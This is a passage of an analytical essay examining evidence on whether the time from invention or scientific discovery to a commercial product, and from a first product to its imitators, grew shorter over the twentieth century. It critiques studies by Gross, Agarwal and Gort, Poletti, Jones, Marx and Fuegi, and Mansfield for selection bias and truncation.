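These limits are rough because the kind of innovation is correlated with the period. Federally funded innovations may have had short lags simply because most of them were recent. Lynn's averages imply that about 8 of the 20 innovations were federally funded. Suppose that funding made no difference and that every innovation took the average time for its period, which was 37, 24 or 14 years. If the periods had seven, seven and six innovations, and the federally funded ones were three from between the wars and five from after 1945, these eight would average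 18 years and the other twelve 31. Lynn's actual figures are 19 and 31. The decline in lags over time could therefore account for the whole funding gap, in which case a change in funding explains none of the decline.

The true gap between the markets could also exceed 14 years, because consumer products' average lag would be too high if they were concentrated in the early, slow period. The two limits cannot be added together to explain the whole decline, since an innovation can be both federally funded and a consumer product. The Commission did not print the table needed to settle the matter, which would classify the 20 innovations by market, funding and period together.

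Whether a composition effect counts as an error depends on the question being asked. If the economy shifted towards products that reach the market quickly, the typical wait did become shorter, even if no company got faster at the same kind of work. If only the compiler's selection of products shifted, neither the typical wait nor the speed of companies changed.

### Thirteen technologies from the UK Energy Research Centre

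More recent evidence comes from research on climate policy. Governments have to decide how much to spend on inventing new low-carbon technologies and how much on deploying existing ones, and new inventions will help only if they arrive in time. The UK Energy Research Centre therefore commissioned UKERC's *A review of the evidence on the time taken for new technologies*. Hanna and colleagues produced a working paper in 2015, and a journal version followed: Gross, Hanna and colleagues (2018), in *How long does innovation and commercialisation in the energy sectors take?*

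The journal version dates invention from the first laboratory test of a prototype and ends the first phase when the product enters the market, so this phase is close to the innovation lag. These are the results in order of invention:

| Technology | Kind | Invented | Years to market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | New product | 1885 | 23 |
| Cathode-ray television | New product | 1912 | 26 |
| Nuclear power | Electricity | 1941 | 18 |
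| Combined-cycle gas turbine | Electricity | 1949 | 26 |
| Solar power | Electricity | 1954 | 37 |
| Video cassette recorder | New product | 1956 | 19 |
| Wind power | Electricity | 1957 | 22 |
| Cash machine and card | New product | 1964 | 7 |
| Mobile phone | Replacement | 1970 | 13 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb | Replacement | 1976 | 5 |
| Lithium-ion battery | Replacement | 1979 | 12 |
| Liquid-crystal television | Replacement | 1988 | 5 |
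| LED light | Replacement | 1992 | 10 |

The newer technologies appear to have much shorter lags. The median is 23 years for the seven from 1957 or earlier and 8.5 years for the six later ones. Each of the earlier seven took longer than any of the later six. Gross and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the total time to widespread use, but thought a larger and more evenly spread sample was needed to confirm it.

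The kinds of technology also changed almost completely. All four ways of generating electricity date from 1941 to 1957, and all five replacements for existing products date from 1970 or later. The median lag was 24 years for electricity, 21 for new products and 10 for replacements. The maker of a flat television did not have to wait for broadcasters or persuade people to watch television, whereas a new kind of power station has to work on a large scale before a utility will buy it.

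Within each kind of invention, the evidence for shortening is much weaker. The electricity lags did not fall between 1941 and 1957, and the lags for replacement products show no clear trend after 1970. The LED light took twice as long as the compact fluorescent bulb, which does the same job. Only the lags for new products shortened, from 23 years for the car and 26 for the cathode-ray television to 19 for the video recorder and 7 for the cash machine. This pattern is consistent with a real shortening, but there are only four cases.

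Some of the dates are also debatable. Gross and colleagues dated the car's market entry to Ford's Model T in 1908, although a source they cite dates the American industry's commercial start to 1900. Using 1900 would cut the car's lag from 23 years to 15. They dated solar power's market entry to grid-connected panels in Germany in 1991, but Bell Laboratories built an outdoor panel to power telephone lines in 1955, a year after it invented the cell. The gas turbine's 26-year lag excludes 15 years in which Europe restricted generating electricity from gas, because Gross and colleagues counted those years in the next phase.

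The median lags for each kind of technology barely changed between the original review and the journal version. Gross's *Innovation in energy* gives results from the original review, which covered 14 technologies. The median lags were 24 years for electricity, 21.5 for new consumer products and 11 for replacements. The time to widespread use changed more, because the journal version defined that stage differently. For electricity, the median total time fell from 50 years to 43.

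Both reviews are subject to survivorship bias. Gross and colleagues deliberately left out failed technologies and chose ones that had good data and that policymakers would recognise as widely used. An invention from 1990 with a lag as long as solar power's would still not have been on sale when they published, so it could not have been included. Their sample is therefore better evidence that lags differ by kind of technology than that lags shortened over time.

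### What a fair sample needs

To avoid these problems, a researcher should start from a source compiled before it was known which inventions would succeed, such as patents, an exhibition catalogue or a technical journal's reports of new devices. The researcher should then select cases at random, or by a rule that uses only information available at the time. Gellman's panel of experts did not meet this standard, because it rated innovations already on the market.

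The list must also keep inventions that never reached the market, since without them nobody can calculate what share of inventions reached the market within a given time. Drug development costs also depend on whether failures are counted. Edgerton cites an estimate of about $400 million for developing one approved drug, which is more than the successful projects alone cost because it includes abandoned projects.

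Including failures requires a large sample. If one patented invention in ten reached the market, a researcher would need 1,000 patents from each period to get 100 completed lags. Patents are also an imperfect starting point, because patent laws changed over time and some inventors wanted patents more than others did. But this selection at least happens before anyone knows how the invention will fare.

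Finally, the comparison should cover one sector, or at least treat each sector separately. Among the early sources, Enos's study of oil refining comes closest to doing this. The Burton process is best left out because its lag could be either 3 or 24 years. The four other cracking processes that used heat and pressure, which Enos dated to 1909 to 1915, took an average of 10.5 years to go from invention to commercial use. The four that used catalysts, invented between 1927 and 1937, took an average of 10.8 years.

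The lag in refining therefore stayed about the same, even though independent inventors had supplied several of the earlier ideas and oil companies' research departments were producing new processes by the end. The two inventions that Enos attributed to company researchers took 8 and 13 years, much like the rest. This counts against the idea that industrial laboratories shortened lags everywhere. However, it is only one industry, and Enos chose these processes because they had succeeded, so the study cannot show whether the laboratories brought a larger share of their inventions to market.

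## Testing the fall in time to competitor entry

Unlike the lag in oil refining, the time rivals took to follow a new product fell steeply, more so than any lag discussed so far. Agarwal and Gort put it at almost 33 years for products from the turn of the century and 3.4 years for those of 1967 to 1986. That is a drop of about 90%, compared with a little over 60% for Lynn's total.

### The products and the directory

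The research began with Michael Gort and Steven Klepper, whose 1982 study tracked 46 products from their first sale through the entry and later exit of competing firms. The products ranged from phonograph records and outboard motors to jet engines and nuclear reactors. Agarwal (1998), in *Evolutionary trends of industry variables*, kept 31 of them and added contact lenses and video cassette recorders to cover more recent decades. The 2001 study also covers 46 products, but they may not be the same ones as in the 1982 study.

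Entry dates came from the *Thomas Register of American Manufacturers*, an annual directory of firms and the goods they sell. A researcher using it has to decide which heading counts as the product. Agarwal dropped nylon and computers, among others, because their listings were missing or their definitions had changed, and replaced penicillin and streptomycin with the broader group "antibiotics". Under the broader definition, competitor entry no longer requires a second firm selling penicillin, because a firm selling streptomycin also counts. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a survey of research on early entrants, lists the choice of product among the field's ambiguities, since the "first" product may be fundamentally new, a new generation of an old one, or an old one in a new country.

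The end of the interval is also open to interpretation. Agarwal and Gort stopped counting when later competitors began to enter, which could mean the arrival of the first rival or the start of a wave of them, and these can be years apart. *An Empirical Study of Declining Lead Times*, by Poletti, Engelland and Ling, uses the example of VisiCalc, the first user-friendly spreadsheet program, which went on sale in May 1979. SuperCalc followed nine months later and Microsoft's Multiplan after 30 months. Lotus 1-2-3 arrived after 44 months and soon outsold VisiCalc, but Poletti and colleagues count it as a new product because it combined a spreadsheet with graphics and a database.

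Gort and Klepper divided the life of a market into five stages. In the first, the market has one or a few sellers. Then many firms enter, the number of firms levels off, more firms leave than enter, and finally the market matures. The first stage most closely matches the competitor-entry interval, though it can continue after one or two rivals have entered. Agarwal and Gort (1996), in *The Evolution of Markets and Entry, Exit and Survival of Firms*, measured the length of the first stage for 25 products and found a mean of 9.8 years and a median of 7.

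These figures suggest that the early average of 33 years is based on at most five products. If all 25 products had a first stage, those stages totalled 244 years. Five products averaging 33 years would account for 165 of those years, and a sixth would leave too few for the median to reach 7. The figure of 3.4 years at the other end of the trend is also based on few products, five according to Poletti and colleagues.

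### Reasons for rivals to come sooner or later

Agarwal and Gort saw reasons why the interval might lengthen or shorten over a century. While a firm has a market to itself, it can make entry harder by taking out patents, building plants large enough to lower its costs, tying up distributors and raw materials, and getting customers used to a product that is troublesome to replace. If technology became more complicated and factories larger, newcomers might have needed longer to catch up.

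Agarwal and Gort favoured the explanation that first movers lost much of their absolute cost advantage, which is the ability to make a product more cheaply than a newcomer could at any scale of production. A firm usually has this advantage because it knows something the newcomer does not. They concluded that knowledge and skills had become easier to transfer between firms, and that the growth of markets had also helped.

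The mechanism fits Gort and Klepper's theory, which separates what firms in a market know from what outsiders know. Firms enter while outsiders have plenty of useful knowledge. Once the established firms know more, entry all but stops and the less efficient firms leave. Anything that gives outsiders the knowledge they need sooner should therefore lead the first rivals to enter earlier.

In their 1996 paper, Agarwal and Gort named two ways that knowledge reaches rivals: trade and professional journals, and the hiring of experienced technicians and managers. A rival that hires someone with the right experience need not repeat years of trial and error. Agarwal and Gort were describing how a single market ages, but both channels could also have grown across the whole economy. They also noted that innovations early in a market's life are more often fundamental and easy for followers to adopt,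 whereas later refinements tend to stay with the firms that made them.

This is plausible, but data on 46 products are hardly enough to separate one cause from another. Trade journals, technical education, markets and foreign competition all grew during the century, so each would be correlated with a shrinking interval even if only one of them mattered.

We can be more confident that patents played a smaller part. For nearly the whole period, a US patent lasted 17 years from grant, so a single basic patent could not have kept competitors out for 33 years. In the last group, the average competitor entered when a patent granted at the product's introduction would still have had more than 13 years left.

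Poletti and colleagues describe a 2003 study by Vakratsas, Rao and Kalyanaram of 95 products introduced before 1984, which also found a decline in the interval, especially in the later periods. The study offered another explanation, that followers have reason to hurry because they lose more market share the longer the first firm stays ahead. But this could explain a trend only if that loss grew over time or firms became more aware of it.

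### The rate of decline

Agarwal and Gort also fitted a trend line, whose slope Poletti and colleagues give as −0.0293 per year. The slope does not seem to be measured in years, because the interval would then have shortened by only 2.3 years over eight decades, and the average fell by almost 30.

The regression almost certainly used the logarithm of the interval, because the slope makes sense as a proportional change. If the first group of products covered twenty years, like the last, the midpoints of the two groups are 80 years apart. An interval of 33 years that shrinks by 2.93 per cent a year falls to a little over 3 years after 80 years, close to the 3.4 observed. At that rate, the wait for a rival halves about every 24 years.

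### Products still waiting for a rival

The 2001 study groups products by year of introduction. This exposes the recent groups to right truncation, because a product that still had no competitor had no interval to average. Gort and Klepper's pool probably included few such products anyway, since they had assembled it to study how the number of firms in a market grows.

The truncation formula for exponential intervals shows how much of the fall this could explain. Suppose that the true mean stayed at 33 years throughout. The average in the last group then depends on when its products came out and when the data stopped. Agarwal's related papers use directories up to 1991, while the title of the 2001 study ends at 1986. There is also a conflict over the products themselves, because Poletti and colleagues date the last group to 1980–84, not 1967–86. With introductions spread evenly over each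 period, the expected averages, to the nearest half-year, are:

| Last group introduced | Data end in | Average expected if the true mean stayed at 33 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1967–86 | 1991 | 7.5 |
| 1967–86 | 1986 | 6 |
| 1980–84 | 1991 | 4.5 |
| 1980–84 | 1986 | 2 |

With the dates in Agarwal and Gort's own summary, truncation alone would give an average roughly twice as high as the one they found. With the dates in Poletti and colleagues, truncation could account for nearly all of the fall, or more than all of it. The original summary is the more reliable source for its own data, so the first two rows are more likely to apply. But the last two would also be roughly right if most of the five products came out near the end of the period.

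Even in the first two rows, five products are few enough for chance to matter. If the true mean had still been 33 years, five products would average 3.4 years or less about 4 per cent of the time with data to 1991, and about 9 per cent of the time with data to 1986. Chance and truncation together are unlikely to explain the fall, but the possibility is not negligible.

If the interval did fall, truncation makes little difference to the estimate. An observed average of 3.4 years would correspond to a true mean of about 4 years if the data run to 1991, or about 5 years if they run to 1986.

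These calculations depend on the assumption that times to competitor entry follow an exponential distribution. If half of all products instead attracted a rival after 3 years and the other half after 63, the mean would still be 33 years, but a sample that followed its products for less than 25 years would record entry only for the first half and show an average of 3 years. There is no sign of such a split in Agarwal and Gort's 1996 figures, where the median first stage is 72 per cent of the mean, compared with 69 per cent for an exponential distribution. But that comparison pools products from all periods, so it cannot rule out a long tail among the recent ones.

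### Older records and longer intervals

The measured intervals for the earliest products may be too long. The company behind the *Thomas Register* dates from 1898, eleven years after the earliest introductions in the study, so the year of first sale for those products must have come from another source, such as a history of the industry. If the year of competitor entry came from the directory, a product introduced in 1887 could not show an interval of less than 11 years, even if a rival had appeared within months.

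This gap by itself can add no more than 11 years to any product's interval, and it adds nothing to products introduced after the directory began. The headings could cause larger errors, because a directory has little reason to create a heading for a new product until several firms sell it. An early rival may have spent years under a broader heading, where nobody would count it. Agarwal's trouble with nylon and computers shows that missing and changing headings affected even well-known products. Early editions probably also missed more small firms than later ones did.

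All of these faults would make the early intervals too long and exaggerate the decline. An early interval could also be too short, if historians overlooked an obscure first seller and dated the product from a better-known firm. But the mean of 33 years is probably too high, and because it covers only a few products, one or two wrong dates could move it by several years.

Rounding is a smaller concern. Poletti and colleagues criticised the directory for giving dates only to the nearest year, which is coarse when the interval is about three years. Rounding errors are random, so they should largely cancel out in an average.

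### Rivals after 1984

Poletti and colleagues extended the question to 2004 with a method meant to avoid choosing products by their later fame. They went through every *Wall Street Journal* article from 1985 to 2004 that announced a new product. Three researchers read each announcement and kept the product only if all three judged it new to the world rather than an improvement on an existing product. The researchers then searched newspapers, trade journals and databases for each product's first two imitators. They left out medicines and cars, because clinical trials and advance publicity reveal such products long before they go on sale.

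This gave 630 products, of which 423 faced at least one rival and 158 faced a second. The average wait for the first rival fell 55 per cent, from 377 days in 1985 to 171 days in 2004, and stayed below a year from 1993 onwards. Poletti and colleagues saw no sign that the decline was slowing.

These figures are not comparable with Agarwal and Gort's series. The 48 products of 1985 and 1986 averaged 1.05 years, less than a third of the 3.4 years that the earlier study gives for a period ending in 1986. The gap reflects differences between the studies, not a sudden speed-up in competition. Agarwal and Gort chose products for their historical importance, including patented medicines, while about a third of the pairs in the later study are food and drink, and the largest single group is soaps, cleaning products and cosmetics. A new yogurt can be imitated much faster than a gyroscope. The later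 study also measures the time from one announcement to the next, rather than from first sale to first sale.

The slope that Poletti and colleagues found, −0.031, is in years of waiting time per calendar year, whereas the earlier slope of −0.0293 is almost certainly a proportional change per year. The closeness of the two numbers therefore does not support their conclusion that the old trend continued unchanged. As a proportion, the fall from 377 days to 171 is about 4 per cent a year, faster than the 2.9 per cent of the previous century. Their straight line also cannot continue for long, since it reaches a wait of zero in the early 2020s.

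A changing mix of industries does not seem to explain the decline. Poletti and colleagues divided the sample into early, middle and late thirds and used a chi-square test to compare the industries in each third with those in the whole sample. The largest result was 11.1. They gave the threshold for a significant difference as 13.1, but the correct value for 24 industries is about 35, so the differences were further from significance than they reported. The test cannot detect a change within an industry, such as a shift from new kinds of computer to new computer accessories.

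Truncation affects only the last part of the series. No product in the sample waited more than 625 days for its first rival, so if the search ended with 2004, every product announced before the spring of 2003 had enough time for a rival to appear. The 2004 average is probably too low, because it could include a product announced that autumn only if a rival appeared within weeks or months.

The limit of 625 days is suspicious. The study found no rival for a third of the products, and for the rest, no first rival appeared after day 625, even though products from 1985 had almost twenty years to attract one. Some rivals must have arrived later, but the search probably missed them because newspapers have little reason to report the second version of a product that is already several years old. If so, the averages describe only quick imitation, and part of the trend could reflect changes in what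 the press found worth covering.

The share of products with rivals is more informative than the average wait. If the wait were exponential with a mean of 33 years, only about 5 per cent of products would have a rival within 625 days. In this sample 67 per cent did, and the true share could only be higher, since the search may have missed some rivals. So by the end of the century ordinary new products were imitated far sooner than they would have been if the average wait were still 33 years. Nobody has calculated the same share for the products of 1900, when a new soap may also have had imitators within two years.

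The interval between the second and third firms hardly changed. It averaged 115 days overall, and went from 108 days in the first two years of the study to 103 in the last two. The faster spread of knowledge alone does not explain this well, because it should help the third firm as much as the second. Poletti and colleagues suggested that firms expect to gain much more from being second than from being third, and that those that miss second place prefer to take time and improve the product. The interval may also have had little room to fall, since it was already under four months.

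On balance, the evidence favours a real decline in the time to competitor entry. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* also concludes from the literature as a whole that competitors now respond faster than in an earlier era, both by imitating a new product and by offering substitutes. The size of the decline over the whole century is much less certain, because the start and end of Agarwal and Gort's series rest on few products and on records of very different quality.

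### Faster rivals and the innovation lag

Competitors can follow a new product sooner even if the lag from invention to first sale has not shortened. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) dates the first electric dishwasher to 1889 and its first sale to 1912, a lag of 23 years that does not depend on how soon a second manufacturer brought one out. (The "incubation time" in the title is the innovation lag, not the incubation period in Lynn's study.) The trash compactor was on the market in 1971, a year after its inventors had patented it.

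The two intervals can move in opposite directions. Suppose a rival always needs 20 years from an invention to bring out its own version. If the first firm starts selling after 5 years, it has the market to itself for 15. If the first firm takes 18 years, the rival arrives only 2 years later, so the competitor-entry interval falls from 15 years to 2 solely because the first firm was slower.

If Agarwal and Gort were right about why competitors entered sooner, the same changes may still have shortened the lag from invention to commercial introduction. Journals that explain a new technique, engineers who change employers and larger markets can help the first firm turn an invention into a product, as well as help the second firm copy it. But the first firm has to solve problems that nobody has solved before, while its rivals can take the finished product apart. Easier copying also gives the first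 firm less time to recover its costs, which could make it less willing to pay for development.

A direct test would require invention dates for the products whose competitors' entry has already been traced. Klein's review gives these dates for DDT, streptomycin, nylon and penicillin, four of the products in Gort and Klepper's original pool. With dates for the rest of the pool, a researcher could see whether products that reached the market quickly also faced competitors quickly, and whether the lag from invention to introduction and the time to competitor entry fell together.

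## Measuring whether the path from science to products grew longer

Some economists argue that new technology became harder to create as the century went on. If they are right, the path from a scientific finding to a product could have grown longer even if rivals began imitating new products sooner. Their evidence mostly concerns the early part of that path, from discovery to invention, which overlaps with Lynn's incubation period. Nearly all of the decline in the 1966 figures came from a shorter incubation period.

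### The burden of knowledge

Jones (2005), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the 'Death of the Renaissance Man'*, observed that innovators have to learn what earlier generations found out before they can add to it, and that the amount to learn changes as technology advances. If that amount grows, later innovators have to study longer, which leaves fewer years for inventing, or specialize more narrowly, which makes them more dependent on colleagues.

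Jones turned this into a model of how people choose their education. All knowledge lies around a circle, with electronics on one stretch, say, and biochemistry on another. An innovator chooses a place on the circle and a breadth, b, which is the share of the circle to master. The depth of knowledge, D, is how much there is to learn at each point. The cost of education, E, depends on the two multiplied together:

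E = (b × D)^ε

Here ε is a positive number that sets how steeply the cost rises with the amount learned. Jones left open whether D grows as the economy becomes more productive, because a new theory sometimes makes many old ones unnecessary.

Once educated, innovators have ideas at random. Each idea requires expertise over some stretch of the circle. If an innovator's expertise covers that stretch, they can carry out the idea alone. Otherwise, they need at least one partner.

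In the model, people seek more education over time because growing markets make inventions more valuable. Whether they also specialise more narrowly depends on how fast knowledge deepens. In the simplest case, where ε is 1, if innovators get 50 per cent more education but knowledge becomes twice as deep, their breadth falls by a quarter. Someone who would once have mastered 40 per cent of the circle now masters 30 per cent. If ideas of every breadth are equally common, the share of ideas that need a partner rises from 60 to 70 per cent.

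Jones's model also predicts that innovators in fields with deeper knowledge will specialise more and work in larger teams, but will not study for longer. People choose fields partly by what they can earn, and in the model they adjust to a deep field by narrowing their expertise.

Jones tested these predictions using US patents and the ages of 55,000 inventors. The age at first innovation, a stand-in for the length of education, rose by 0.6 years per decade. Team size grew by 17 per cent per decade and a measure of specialisation by 6 per cent. These trends held across a wide range of technologies. The length of education was similar across fields, but teams were larger and inventors more specialised in fields where each patent built on more knowledge. In separate data on Nobel Prize winners and great inventors, the mean age at the great achievement rose at about the same rate as the age at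 first innovation, by about six years over the twentieth century.

This is good evidence that innovators' careers changed, but it does not measure lags. A scientist who makes a discovery at 39 instead of 33 has spent longer preparing, but that time comes before the discovery. The model has no lag. Jones assumed that innovators can implement an idea as soon as it arrives and that forming a team costs nothing.

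Outside the model, finding the right partner can take time, as Jones illustrated with the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and worked out the theory with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their design into a working chip. The project fell behind, and probably only one person in the world, Federico Faggin, knew how to do the next step. An inventor with all the necessary skills would not have had to wait.

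But the company teams that spread from the 1920s already had such specialists under one employer. Jones's evidence therefore shows why lags might have lengthened, but the growth in teamwork could also have taken place within organisations that kept lags short.

### How old are the papers that patents cite?

US patent applicants must disclose earlier work that bears on their invention, including scientific papers. Subtracting the date of a cited paper from the date of the patent gives a rough measure of how long science takes to reach inventors. This measure covers the step from discovery to invention, so it is weak evidence about the innovation lag.

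Marx and Fuegi extracted 13.1 million citations to papers from the text of US patents since 1836 (*Understanding the Scientific Heritage of Innovation*, 2020). Papers cited in the text were 16.6 years old on average. Those cited on the front pages, where lawyers check citations carefully because they help define a patent's legal scope, were 14.4 years old on average. Both averages rose in patents since 1976. Marx and Fuegi later added European patents, bringing the total to 16.8 million citations (*Reliance on science by inventors*, 2022).

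The best-known figures for the trend come from an account of that later version in *Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (Cao, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which puts the average lag at about 8 years in the 1990s and about 15 in 2018. Cao, Lu and colleagues also studied human-computer interaction, the field that designs and tests ways for people to use computers. Across about 23,000 papers from four leading conferences and 70,000 citations to them, the lag averaged 10.5 years, and it grew. Clean energy shows a smaller increase, according to *Tracing the Linkages Between Scientific Research and Energy Innovations*.

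| Papers cited | Earlier lag, in years | Later lag, in years |
|---|---|---|
| All science | about 8 (1990s) | about 15 (2018) |
| Human-computer interaction (median) | about 5 (1989) | about 10 to 15 (2014) |
| Clean energy | about 5 (1980s) | about 8 (more recently) |

The figures for all science are hard to reconcile with the long-run average of 14.4 years. If every citation had a lag of either 8 or 15 years, at most about 9 per cent could have a lag of 8. This is possible, because front-page citations multiplied in the 2010s, so recent patents dominate the average. But it leaves little room for citations from the years in between, so the lag in the 1990s may have been longer than 8 years.

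All three series rise, though, and Cao and colleagues concluded that the transfer of research into practice may be getting less efficient. They did not establish why the lag grew.

### Older citations without slower invention

The lag between a paper and the patents that cite it can overstate how long research takes to reach the market. The human-computer interaction paper that patents cited most appeared in 1985 and described a tablet that could sense several touches at once. According to Cao and colleagues, multi-touch took 22 years to become a product. An Apple patent that cites the paper was issued in 2012. Measured to that date, the lag is 27 years, five years longer than the path to market. Patents cited the paper 708 times, and each new citation raises the average lag, even though the time multi-touch took to reach the market is fixed.

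Cao and colleagues describe the lag's end date as the patent's issue in one passage and its filing in another. The two dates can be years apart, and a growing backlog at the patent office would lengthen a lag measured to the issue date.

Marx and Fuegi linked the longer lags to the growing body of scientific papers, but growth alone cannot explain them. If the literature grows by the same percentage every year, the mix of old and new papers stays the same, and so does the average age of citations if inventors' habits do not change. The average rises only if growth slows. These lags are backward cohorts, measured back from the patent, so the earlier formula applies. Raising the average from 8 years to 15 would require a drastic slowdown, with the literature's annual growth rate falling by 1/8 − 1/15, or almost 6 percentage points.

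Databases can raise the average age of the papers that patents cite, because they let an inventor or lawyer find old papers as easily as new ones. Suppose a 1995 patent cites two papers, 4 and 8 years old, with an average age of 6. A similar 2018 patent cites papers of the same ages, plus two found through a search, 20 and 28 years old. The average age is now 15, even though new science reached the inventor just as quickly.

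Copying citations from earlier patents can also lengthen the measured lag. Marx and Fuegi found that companies often reuse citations from one patent to the next, and that they reuse front-page citations 40 per cent more often than citations in the text. If a company cites a paper from 2000 in a 2005 patent, the lag is 5 years, but if it copies that citation into a 2015 patent, the lag for the new patent is 15 years.

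A better measure is the age of the newest paper that each patent cites, because citing more old papers cannot change it. In human-computer interaction, this lag rose from less than 5 years in 1989 to around 10 in 2011, which easier searching cannot explain, and then fell slightly.

But the field was very young in 1989. Cao and colleagues' data begin with papers from 1980, so a 1989 patent could have a lag of at most 9 years, while a 2014 patent could have a lag of up to 34. This is truncation again, but the missing papers are at the start of the record instead of the end. Even if inventors' habits had never changed, the average lag would have risen from 4 years in 1989 to 11 in 2014, much like the actual increase, assuming that citation ages followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 15 years and that the field published the same number of papers each year.

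The number of papers was growing fast. CHI, the largest of the four conferences, grew from 74 papers in 1982 to 1,200 in 2018, or about 8 per cent a year. With that growth, the same calculation gives a rise from about 3.5 years to 7. The field's youth therefore explains much of the increase but probably not all of it. The lags of other computing fields may also reflect their age. Cao and colleagues found average lags of 10 years for computer vision, 13 for language processing and 17 for artificial intelligence, whose main international conference first met in 1969.

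Papers that patent examiners added were 6 years old on average, compared with 11.8 years for those that applicants supplied. A larger share of citations from applicants would therefore also raise the average age, even if inventors used science as quickly as before.

In 2018, the lag was above 14.6 years for patents that cited only other people's papers, but it had stayed below 6.3 years for patents whose inventors cited their own. Researchers who patent their own work are following a single idea, so their lag is closer to the actual time from paper to invention, and it shows no comparable increase. Self-citations also fell from around 20 per cent of the total to 5 per cent. At 2018 lags, that shift alone would raise the overall average by a little more than a year.

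The contrast could also mean that news of research now takes longer to reach outsiders. That would be a real delay, but researchers cannot use these figures to distinguish it from a habit of citing older papers. A better test would be to count how many of each year's papers were cited in a patent within ten years, because old papers that turned up in later searches would not affect the result.

Cao and colleagues measured forward from each paper to its first patent citation, without a fixed window. The average wait was 7.5 years for all the cited papers but 10.4 years for those published before 2000. They pointed out that including recent papers lowers the average because the longer waits among those papers had not yet ended, so the difference is not evidence of a speed-up. The same papers and patents can thus appear to show lags growing longer when counted backwards from patents and shorter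 when counted forwards from papers.

Direct citations also miss most of the links between science and invention. Even when Marx and Fuegi included citations in the patent text, only 29 per cent of patents cited a paper directly. Many more build on science through other patents. Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones followed chains of citations between patents and could link 61 per cent of patents back to a paper, according to Kellogg Insight. Longer chains would increase the total time from science to technology even if the lag at each link stayed the same.

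### Technology cycle time

Before researchers could match patents with papers on a large scale, they used the technology cycle time, which is the median age of the earlier patents that a patent cites. It measures how soon inventors build on earlier inventions, and analysts take a short cycle time as a sign of a fast-moving field. Few scientific papers lead to patents of their own, as Marx and Fuegi noted, so a field could have a short cycle time and still be slow to use new science.

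Cycle time also depends on how fast patenting is growing. Suppose patenting is constant and the ages of cited patents are exponentially distributed with a mean of 15 years. The median age is then just over 10 years. If patenting instead grows by 3.7 per cent a year, as it did in the United States in the late 1960s, recent patents make up a larger share of those available to cite, and the median falls to less than 7 years. When growth stopped in the 1970s, cycle times would have gradually lengthened again, even if inventors worked as before.

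A surge in patenting can therefore make technology seem to speed up while better access to old papers makes the use of science seem to slow down. Comparing the two measures would not show whether the path to a product had become longer or shorter, because both end at the patent.

### Mansfield's surveys of companies

In *Academic research and industrial innovation* (1991), Edwin Mansfield, who had given evidence to the 1966 Commission, surveyed research executives at a random sample of 76 major American firms in seven industries. He asked which of the new products and processes their firms had introduced between 1975 and 1985 depended on recent academic research. Without that research, the executives reported, about 11 per cent of the products and 9 per cent of the processes could not have been developed or would have been substantially delayed.

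For these innovations, the mean time from the academic finding to commercial introduction was 7.0 years. It ranged from 4.2 years for instruments to 8.8 for drugs and 9.8 for metals, though the metals figure is based on only a few firms. The mean was 6.4 years for another group of innovations, which companies could have developed without the research, but only with much more money and time.

These lags seem short compared with the ages of the papers that patents cite. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) uses 20 years as a rule of thumb for how long basic discoveries take to affect technology. That figure is based on patent citations and on how long changes in research spending take to show up in an industry's productivity.

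Much of the difference arises because Mansfield measured the lag from the last of the findings an innovation needed, whereas a patent's citations also include earlier ones. For a product that drew on discoveries from 1960, 1970 and 1978 and went on sale in 1985, Mansfield's lag would be 7 years, while the average age of the three discoveries would be almost 16.

Mansfield also counted only research from the 15 years before the innovation, so no lag could be longer than that. If lags were exponentially distributed, the average under this limit could never exceed 7.5 years. A true mean of 17 years would produce an average of 6.4, and a true mean of 37 years would produce 7.0. Allowing for the survey's margin of error, Mansfield's average of 7.0 would fit any true mean from about 11 years upwards. But the same average could also arise if most lags fell between, say, 3 and 12 years, in which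 case the limit would exclude very few and 7 years would be about right.

Mansfield took some reassurance from Gellman's sample of innovations from 1953 to 1973. Those based on academic research had a mean lag of 7.2 years, even though Gellman did not apply Mansfield's 15-year limit on the lag. But Gellman counted from the invention, which usually comes later than the research behind it, so the two averages could agree even if the whole path from research to product was much longer than 7 years. The studies also covered firms of different sizes. Companies with fewer than 100 employees introduced almost 60 per cent of Gellman's academic-based innovations, while Mansfield surveyed only major firms. Among Mansfield's firms, larger ones tended to be slower, with about 0.4 years of extra lag for each additional billion dollars of annual sales.

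Mansfield (1998), *Academic research and industrial innovation*, repeated the survey for innovations introduced between 1986 and 1994. This update, which has the same main title as the earlier paper, covered 77 firms and replaced the oil industry with machinery. The overall results were very similar to the earlier ones, but according to AcaWiki's summary, *Academic research and industrial innovation*, the lag between research and innovation had fallen significantly.

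The 15-year limit compresses any change in the average, so a fall would be notable. But the change in which industries were covered could have produced a small decline. The first survey had no reliable lag for oil, so its average gave equal weight to six industries. Adding a seventh with a lag of 4 years would lower the average from 7.0 to about 6.6, even if no company got faster.

The two surveys are close together in time, so they provide little evidence about the century as a whole. But of these measures, only the surveys cover the whole path from research to commercial introduction, and they show no sign that it was getting longer. In human-computer interaction, by contrast, the median age of cited papers was already rising by the early 1990s. These findings are compatible, since companies could have acted faster on the last result they needed while their lawyers cited more and more old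 papers.

### Harder research and slower research

People often cite two other trends as evidence that innovation slowed. One is a decline in output per researcher. Jones noted that employment in research and development had risen sharply in leading economies while productivity growth had stayed flat, and that patents per research worker had fallen across countries and industries. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues made the case more broadly by dividing the rate of progress in each of various fields by the number of researchers working in it.

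This ratio measures effort, and more effort need not mean more time. In computer chips, the best-known example from Bloom and colleagues, doubling the number of transistors on a chip came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, but each doubling still took about two years. Companies kept up the pace by hiring more researchers. Progress would have slowed if they hadn't, so falling productivity can lengthen lags if research budgets do not keep up. Finding out whether it did requires the dates of inventions and their commercial introductions.

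Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported the other trend in 2023, which is that papers and patents had become less disruptive since the middle of the twentieth century. Their index counts a paper as disruptive if later authors cite it without also citing the work it built on, and as consolidating existing knowledge if they usually cite both.

Critics think at least part of the decline comes from the data. Databases lack the reference lists of some older papers, and a paper with no recorded references can get the highest disruption score. Longer reference lists also make it more likely that later authors will cite some of the same earlier work, which lowers the score. Changes in citation habits can therefore distort this index just as they distort the age of citations.

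Lags could have shortened even if research did become less disruptive, since replacements for familiar products had the shortest median lag in Gross and colleagues' sample.

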